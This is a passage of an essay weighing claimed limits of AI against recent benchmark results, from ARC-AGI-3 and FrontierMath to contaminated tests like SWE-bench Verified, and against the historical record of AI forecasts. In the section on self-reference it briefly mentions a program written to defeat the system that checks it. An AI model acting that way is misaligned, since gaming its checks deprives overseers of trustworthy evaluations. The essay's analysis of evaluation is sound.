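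The 100-pair puzzle is easy with four places in the boat, because one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other 99 across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which the models in the Apple study had failed to solve. In that study, Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models fail early on River Crossing because the web contains few examples of it, though Gemini did well on the three-pair version despite any such shortage.

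### What happens with more help

Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles. It attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each extra disc doubles the length of the solution. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems that required working through long circuits. At the greatest depth, one model solved 1 problem in 100 and the other solved none. With a tool for running code, the success rate was 88%.

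Another remedy is to divide the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave a language model one small step at a time and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. LeCun's formula does not account for this sort of error correction.

Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools because they want to test reasoning, and they compare a model that uses tools to the man in Searle's Chinese room. That comparison shifts the question from what a system can do to what it understands. Testing a model without tools is still reasonable, just as a teacher may ask for mental arithmetic, but the result applies only to models without tools.

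These experiments provide little evidence about whether systems can solve new problems. Textbooks explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues even put the method in the prompt. A system that fails under those conditions has failed to carry out a familiar procedure for long enough. That is a serious fault if the system has to process ten thousand invoices, but it is different from the fault Lovelace described.

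### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

The ARC-AGI tests come much closer to what she had in mind. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one task, the left-hand grid of each pair might contain green outlines, and the right-hand grid the same outlines with every closed shape filled in yellow. The solver is then given a new left-hand grid and must draw the right-hand one. Most people see the rule quickly. Each task has a different rule, and the organisers keep the test tasks off the internet, so a model can't look up the answers.

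According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, the language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives a verified score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a task.

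ARC Prize released a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win without wasting moves. People can solve all the games. The table gives the best scores found at three dates, taken from ARC Prize's reports *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

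| Date in 2026 | Model | Score for comparing models | Score with the Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two scores for Astra date from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's Standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions, so the lower score, 62.7%, is the one to compare with the earlier figures. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to it during a long game. The higher score is fair evidence about the whole system, provided those features are general memory aids and contain nothing specific to these games. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

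These results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only repeat solutions it has seen. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith, who expect machines to fail tests that developers keep out of training and renew. But the March scores give sceptics some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grids, while a preview version of it scored 0.37% on the games. ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted moves, so a player can make some progress and still score close to zero. Even so, the model's skill at finding the rule behind a set of grids carried over very little to finding the rules of a game.

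By September, developers had had several months to prepare for this kind of test. They could have built thousands of similar games and trained their models on them, without seeing any of the games used for scoring. If they did, the rise in scores shows that a model trained on many such games can learn a new one, but not how it would do on a kind of test nobody had prepared it for.

### Mathematics that nobody had done

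When people write a test, somebody already knows the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is about as hard as such a test can be. Mathematicians wrote its problems to be as hard as research, and each has an answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 42 of the 43 problems, and then solved the remaining one. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

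The two percentages are for different versions of the test, but corrections can't explain a rise of that size. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch withholds some for this reason, and a score on those alone would be better evidence. A model can also sometimes guess a correct final answer from a pattern, without a correct argument.

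Both reservations matter less for problems that nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

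By 7 October the manuscripts had been public for one day, too short a time for mathematicians to referee even a few of them properly. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and anyone can rerun that check without trusting OpenAI or the model. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

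Lean also supplies the ability to test hypotheses, which critics say language models lack. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models reproduce learned associations and can generate a plausible hypothesis but can't test it. Other systems can do the testing, but they think a model's need for that help confirms their point. They may be right about text-only models, which are the ones they discuss. A model joined to a proof checker is a different system, and if it finds a correct proof of an open problem, the wrong guesses that the checker rejected along the way don't make the proof less correct.

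Quattrociocchi and colleagues are unimpressed by earlier results of this kind. They accept that models have found correct proofs for some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they cite Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, for the view that these proofs mostly come from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. They add that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had tried them.

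Both points are fair, but the first is an odd reason to deny that a result is new. Most published mathematics applies known techniques to problems where nobody had made them work before. If that isn't original, few mathematicians are, which is roughly what Turing suspected. The second point is stronger, and checking the OpenAI manuscripts should help settle it. A proof of something specialists had tried hard to prove for decades would be much better evidence than 700 proofs of things nobody had attempted.

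### Two papers that their judges rejected

Proving a theorem is unusual among research tasks because somebody has already stated the goal exactly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less precisely defined tasks. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

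The work was unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The judges knew the subject better than almost anyone, although they may also have preferred their own approach to it. But two papers are a small sample. NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions, so if the judges applied a similar standard, two ordinary human papers would both have failed about 56% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents do worse than the average researcher, but better evidence that they could not yet be relied on to do good research alone.

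The contrast with mathematics may be due more to feedback than to novelty. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the software immediately checks whether each step is valid, and developers can train the model on millions of these results. No program can check whether an agent's experiment is worth running, or whether a disappointing result points to something interesting. Agents can take on software tasks that would occupy a skilled person for many hours, but those tasks also usually come with tests that check the work.

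### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Everything above assumes that high scores reflect ability, but a model can also score highly because the test was in its training data, a problem called contamination. One way to detect it is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't reveal which wrong answers the examiner chose. Landgrebe and Smith cite work in which some commercial models could supply the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the test was in their training data. They also cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all cases.

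Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public code repositories. Developers reported scores on it for almost every new model. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that strong models often failed, and announced that it would stop reporting scores. It found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

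Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct answers make it look worse. Both flaws can affect the same problem. If a test accepts only solutions that use a function name the problem never mentions, a programmer who hasn't seen the official solution will fail and a model that remembers it will pass, so passing is a sign of memory. The audits therefore show that a score on SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of programming ability, particularly near the top of the scale, but they don't show how capable the models would be without the leaks.

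A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, gives a rough idea of how much leaked solutions raise scores. It includes code that is not publicly available, and the leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, against more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith say that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks account for only part of the gap. But if the models could only recite solutions, they should have scored close to zero on code they had never seen.

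Newly written questions avoid leaks of this kind, and an open problem in mathematics has no known answer to leak. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had actually found existing solutions in papers that the keeper of the list did not know about. A system may also have trained on thousands of questions like a new one, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Contamination is therefore a good reason to doubt a score on an old public test but not a checked proof of an open problem. That leaves the question of how different a new problem has to be from those in the training data.

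### What "new" would have to mean

A problem can be new merely because nobody has met that instance before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Machines have long been able to solve problems that are new in this sense. At the other extreme, a problem may have nothing in common with anything the solver has met. Neither machines nor people can solve such a problem, because nothing they have learned would help.

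A limit that sets machines apart from people has to lie among problems that people can solve without special preparation. The best candidate in the evidence so far is handling a new kind of test on first encounter. People could play the ARC-AGI-3 games when they first saw them, but the models of March 2026 could not, although some had nearly perfect scores on the earlier ARC grid puzzles. If this limit is real, the same thing should happen with the next unfamiliar kind of test. If a model does about as well as people on the day that test is released, that would be reason to abandon the idea.

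The limit might instead apply to work that gives the system no feedback on whether its approach is working. Kirgis and colleagues' study suggests this but is far too small to establish it. A larger version could give agents and human researchers the same unpublished questions and have judges assess the papers without knowing who wrote them.

A third possibility is that machines can recombine ideas but can't produce a new one. This would be closest to Lovelace's remark and is the hardest to test, because the training data of a model trained on today's internet already covers every famous idea. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1970 and ask it how two strangers can exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976. Success would be impressive, but the question would supply part of the discovery, since most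 people at the time assumed that the strangers would have to share a key beforehand and never thought to ask how they could do without one.

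## What the record of past limit claims shows

Nobody can yet test whether machines are unable to have a new idea, but there have been decades to test many older claims about AI's limits. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost a game to the program Mac Hack. There are enough cases like this that one could argue the limits people claim today will probably be overcome too, since most earlier ones were.

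It helps to check what people claimed before counting how many were wrong. Dreyfus's remark described the programs of 1965, so his loss to a 1967 program didn't refute it. His bolder claims about chess are the ones to judge him on.

### Ten claims and what became of them

In 1960 Mortimer Taube, a librarian who pioneered the indexing of documents by machine, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He didn't deny that a machine could choose good moves. He thought that part of playing chess is seeing the board, for instance seeing that a line of squares is empty, and that a machine which works this out by calculation isn't playing in the usual sense. This is closer to a claim about mind, so it isn't refuted by the fact that chess programs have long been stronger than any person. A better objection is that blind people play chess without seeing the board.

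Most of the other claims in the table concern performance. Dreyfus quotes a 1963 prediction by Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary for translation. Oettinger expected that, for the foreseeable future, print-reading devices would be able to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewritten pages.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers were well suited to rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and to simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. He expected them to make only a little progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess. He thought they could not handle everyday activities at all, including translating a natural language, guessing riddles and recognising distorted patterns.

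Watanabe (1974), in *Paradigmatic Symbol*, contrasted the abstract symbols of artificial intelligence with the symbols people think in. For a person, one object, such as a neighbour's dog, can call to mind a flexible range of similar things without further rules to interpret it.

LeCun made the most specific claim in a January 2022 interview. When somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

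| Year | Claim | Scope | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Taube: machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football" | Every machine | Playing well does not refute what he meant |
| 1963 | Oettinger: print readers "will handle only materials with great uniformity of layout and type design" | Devices of "the foreseeable future" | Fell in the 1970s |
| 1965 | Dreyfus: complex formal tasks such as chess are "amenable to only a small extent" | Digital computers | Fell by 1997 |
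| 1965 | Dreyfus: tasks such as translation are "totally intractable" | Digital computers | Fell gradually |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert: small-patch detectors cannot recognise a connected figure | One architecture | Stands, by proof |
| 1974 | Watanabe: artificial intelligence "functions in terms of abstract symbols" | Artificial intelligence in general | No longer true in general, since networks learn from particular examples |
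| 1980 | Searle: running a program is not enough for understanding | Every computer | Stands; performance cannot refute it |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: a system that knows only text will have no useful advice about an angry bear | Systems trained only on text | The example fell; the claim about meaning stands |
| 2022 | LeCun: no model will learn from text that an object moves with its table | Systems trained only on text | Fell within about a year |
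| 2022 | Landgrebe and Smith: AGI is impossible | Every computer | Open, unless current models already count as AGI |

LeCun's example was easy to refute because it was so specific, which is to his credit. It is no longer a useful test, because models can now train on the interview and the many discussions of it. Repeating the experiment would need a less obvious case, such as which of three stacked objects falls off when somebody jerks the table.

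### Looking for predictions in philosophy

Searle's claim will stay in the table whatever machines do. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) suggest testing such arguments at least indirectly, by drawing a prediction from the intuitions behind an argument, even if its author might reject that prediction. Lucas's argument sets no clear limit on what machines can achieve, but they think the intuition behind it is that sentences like Gödel's cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. From this they derive a weaker claim: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs".

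Self-reference hasn't been much of a practical obstacle for AI so far. Language models discuss sentences that refer to themselves without breaking down, and their worst faults, such as making up facts, have other causes. A program written to defeat the system that checks it does cause trouble, but that is a narrow case. None of this refutes J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines, because Lucas never predicted that self-reference would cause practical problems. It does suggest that an engineer could accept his whole argument without changing her plans.

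The same method yields three predictions from Searle's paper on the Chinese room:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbolic programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach will fail.
- If one team uses ordinary programming and another uses brain-like components, the second is more likely to pass the Turing test, other things being equal.

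Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two correct, because the field had moved away from symbolic programs, and thought it too early to judge the third. Their verdict on the first is generous, because the shift shows that the old approach had problems but not that philosophy helped to solve them. Developers built language models without settling what meaning is.

The prediction about brain-like components now looks wrong. GPT-4.5 passed for a human in text chats while running on ordinary digital hardware. Neural networks borrow some ideas from the brain, but Searle counts even a perfect simulation of neurons as just another program. The prediction also needs an extra premise, that understanding is harder to simulate for a system that doesn't have it. Armstrong and colleagues call this premise reasonable, but the Chinese room argument doesn't support it.

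Extraction can also show that an argument predicts very little. Bruce Edmonds, building on a mathematical result known as "no free lunch", showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his result doesn't rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### How well Dreyfus did

Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's 1965 report "astoundingly prescient" about the AI of its day. He saw that programs would struggle with ambiguous language and with context, and that people recognise objects by processes they are not aware of. He also noticed a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment.

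His evidence for the cycle was good. Machine translation began with a working mechanical dictionary in 1954. Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on research, which mainly revealed how complicated language is. After Herbert Gelernter's program proved simple theorems in geometry, he expected interesting new theorems in number theory by 1963, but none came. The chess program that Herbert Simon built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

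Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reached a similar verdict. He had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but found Dreyfus's report largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Like Armstrong and colleagues, he was reading it half a century later, and he admits he can't know whether it would have persuaded him at the time.

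It is less clear how broadly Dreyfus meant his claims. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. On that reading, today's language models don't count against him. But Dreyfus writes in his summary that progress in the harder areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", and in his conclusion he looks forward to "non-digital automata". In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert also treats him as explaining why machines can play checkers but not chess. The text fits better with the broad reading, on which he meant all digital computers, and on that reading he was wrong.

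Armstrong and colleagues therefore call him overconfident as well as prescient. They even soften his position by accident, quoting him as writing that the boundary of what computers can do "may be near" when he wrote that it "is near".

They conclude from the case that a sensible reader in 1965 had good reason to trust the computer scientists over a philosopher with no background in the field, and would have been misled. Trusting outsiders in general would be no better, because most of them are wrong too.

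### The optimists' record

The computer scientists' optimism goes back to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten people were to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems only humans could solve and improve themselves. The organisers expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these.

Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, since every task turned out to be far harder than the organisers thought. That is true, but the proposal's target of a significant advance on one problem was fairly modest. The proposal is better evidence of how badly experts can misjudge difficulty. The organisers had seen computers perform calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and had no particular reason to think that ordinary English would be harder for computers.

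Herbert Simon's predictions were more specific. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines capable of tackling the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, some sixteen years later than his earlier date.

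Some famous examples of over-optimism are less reliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying so, and that the article was full of errors, including calling Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky did forecast success within a generation in his 1967 book.

Muehlhauser also defends Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. This defence doesn't quite work, because even if machines were better at every job, people could still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind. Simon's expectation therefore doesn't make his technical forecast any less bold.

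Some in the field were less hopeful. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and, on most definitions, the second had been proved wrong by 2022, but the third could still be right.

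Armstrong and colleagues also examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012. In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions varied about as much as the non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively. However, Muehlhauser points out that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one blogger interviewed, so they may not represent the field.

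Self-driving cars have a similar history. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 no Tesla was carrying passengers without a human driver. Waymo was running driverless taxis by then, though only in part of the Phoenix area, so anyone who had said in 2019 that they were impossible would also have been wrong.

The record also shows why forecasters shouldn't mark their own work. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book of predictions, many of them for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers judged 42% true or weakly true, which is impressive for such specific predictions. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned put his success rate far higher, in one case at 94% (102 out of 108).

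### Why counting the failures misleads

In the table of limit claims, six of the ten have fallen, at least in the form given there. Laplace's rule of succession turns a count like this into a forecast. It assumes that every claim has the same unknown chance of falling, and that before seeing any evidence we think all values of that chance equally likely. If s claims out of n have fallen, the rule gives

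P(the next claim falls) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

If six of ten claims have been proved wrong, the rule gives (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 58%. Somebody who collects famous mistakes could easily list ten claims of which nine have been proved wrong, and the rule would then give (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83%. The two estimates differ only because different claims were chosen from the same history.

The choice of which past claims to cite is rarely neutral, because a failed claim makes a better story. Few people collect quotations from computer scientists who correctly said that no program would solve the halting problem. Suppose people made 100 limit claims and half of them turned out to be wrong. If we remember nine-tenths of the wrong claims and one-tenth of the correct ones, we will remember 45 failures and 5 successes, and conclude that 90% of limits fall.

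Laplace's rule also treats the next claim as a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. But researchers solve the easier problems first, so the remaining limits are harder on average than those already overcome. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, saw this happen in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was close, but they had solved only the simplest ones.

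The record can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a claim that stands today may be refuted later. Anyone making this table in 1990 would have listed Dreyfus's claims about chess and translation as standing. Landgrebe and Smith's book is only four years old, so the fact that its claims still stand is weak evidence that they are right.

The count should exclude three claims. Better performance can't refute Searle's claim or Taube's, and nothing will refute Minsky and Papert's because it is a theorem. Six of the remaining seven claims have been refuted, so the rule gives 7/9, or about 78%. That figure applies only to claims about performance, so it isn't the probability that Searle is wrong.

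The six failures are also not independent. The claim about chess failed because of deep search, and Oettinger's failed because of optical character recognition. The other four failed largely because of one development, neural networks that learn from examples. If we count developments rather than claims, there are three failures and one claim still open, and the rule gives 4/6, or about 67%.

The same history supports anything from 58% to 83%, depending on how we count it. Asking why somebody expected a limit to hold is more useful. Oettinger and Dreyfus relied heavily on what the programs of their time did badly, which is the kind of induction Turing had warned against. Minsky and Papert proved a theorem and applied it only to the machines it covered.

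The number also doesn't show when a limit will be overcome. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind, where people know that enough work and money will solve the problem, and insight, where somebody has to have a new idea. If overcoming a limit takes only faster chips, the trend in chip speeds can give a rough date. If it takes an insight, predicting the date is more like predicting when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century.

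### When a critic may change the test

A critic of AI can have a good reason to change a test, and chess is the best example. Defenders of AI often complain that critics move the goalposts, setting a test and then saying it never mattered after a machine passes it. Chen and colleagues make a version of this complaint about critics of language models.

Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field that explains why early researchers cared so much about chess. They believed that anyone who discovered the essence of great chess playing would have discovered the core of human intelligence, and could apply the same principles elsewhere. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since the only good chess players were people, who could also do many other things.

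Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 in choosing a move. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or understand a newspaper. The researchers had treated good chess as a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without it. The result therefore gave optimists as much reason as critics to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

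Deep Blue's 1997 victory did refute a claim about chess itself. Dreyfus had argued that good players zero in on a promising part of the board without checking every piece, and then count out the possible moves. He thought machines could only count out, and that this would not be enough to play well. After 1997 a defender of Dreyfus could still say that people don't play as Deep Blue does, but not that Dreyfus had been right about how well computers would play.

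Even the fallback claim that computers can't zero in on promising moves became testable. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. It could examine so few because its neural network judged which moves were worth considering. This is much closer than conventional search to what Dreyfus thought computers couldn't do. A critic can still say that AlphaZero has no fringe of consciousness, but that is now a claim about its mind rather than its abilities.

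In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. Each is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. Levesque hoped that a program would need knowledge and reasoning to get them right. By 2019 language models were answering about 90% correctly, yet few researchers concluded that the models could think.

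Doubters have a good reason to reject a model's result if they can show that it relied on hints in the wording, as BERT did on the test of following arguments. But if the model keeps succeeding on new sentences without those hints, a critic who still calls the test worthless is moving the goalposts, because their only reason is that a machine passed it.

Optimists also change tests. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that on this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

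### How forecasts of 2025 and 2026 turned out

Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that experts judge better when they get quick feedback. Someone forecasting human-level AI decades ahead never gets it, but the results of forecasts about next year's test scores come in soon enough for forecasters to learn from them.

Experts have lately been too cautious in their forecasts of benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same experts may not be too cautious about everything, because benchmarks favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and developers can train for those directly. An expert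 could greatly underestimate next year's mathematics scores and still be about right on when AI will be able to run a laboratory.

Forecasts from AI companies have tended to err the other way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. Amodei had therefore expected the change too soon even for his own company, which had more reason than most to use AI for programming. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast that it would stay there would have been much less accurate.

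OpenAI met one of its deadlines, by its own account. In October 2025 it set itself the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had one. By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result. Outside assessors might agree with its judgment, but they scored Kurzweil's predictions at 42%, while an investigation he had commissioned scored them at 94%.
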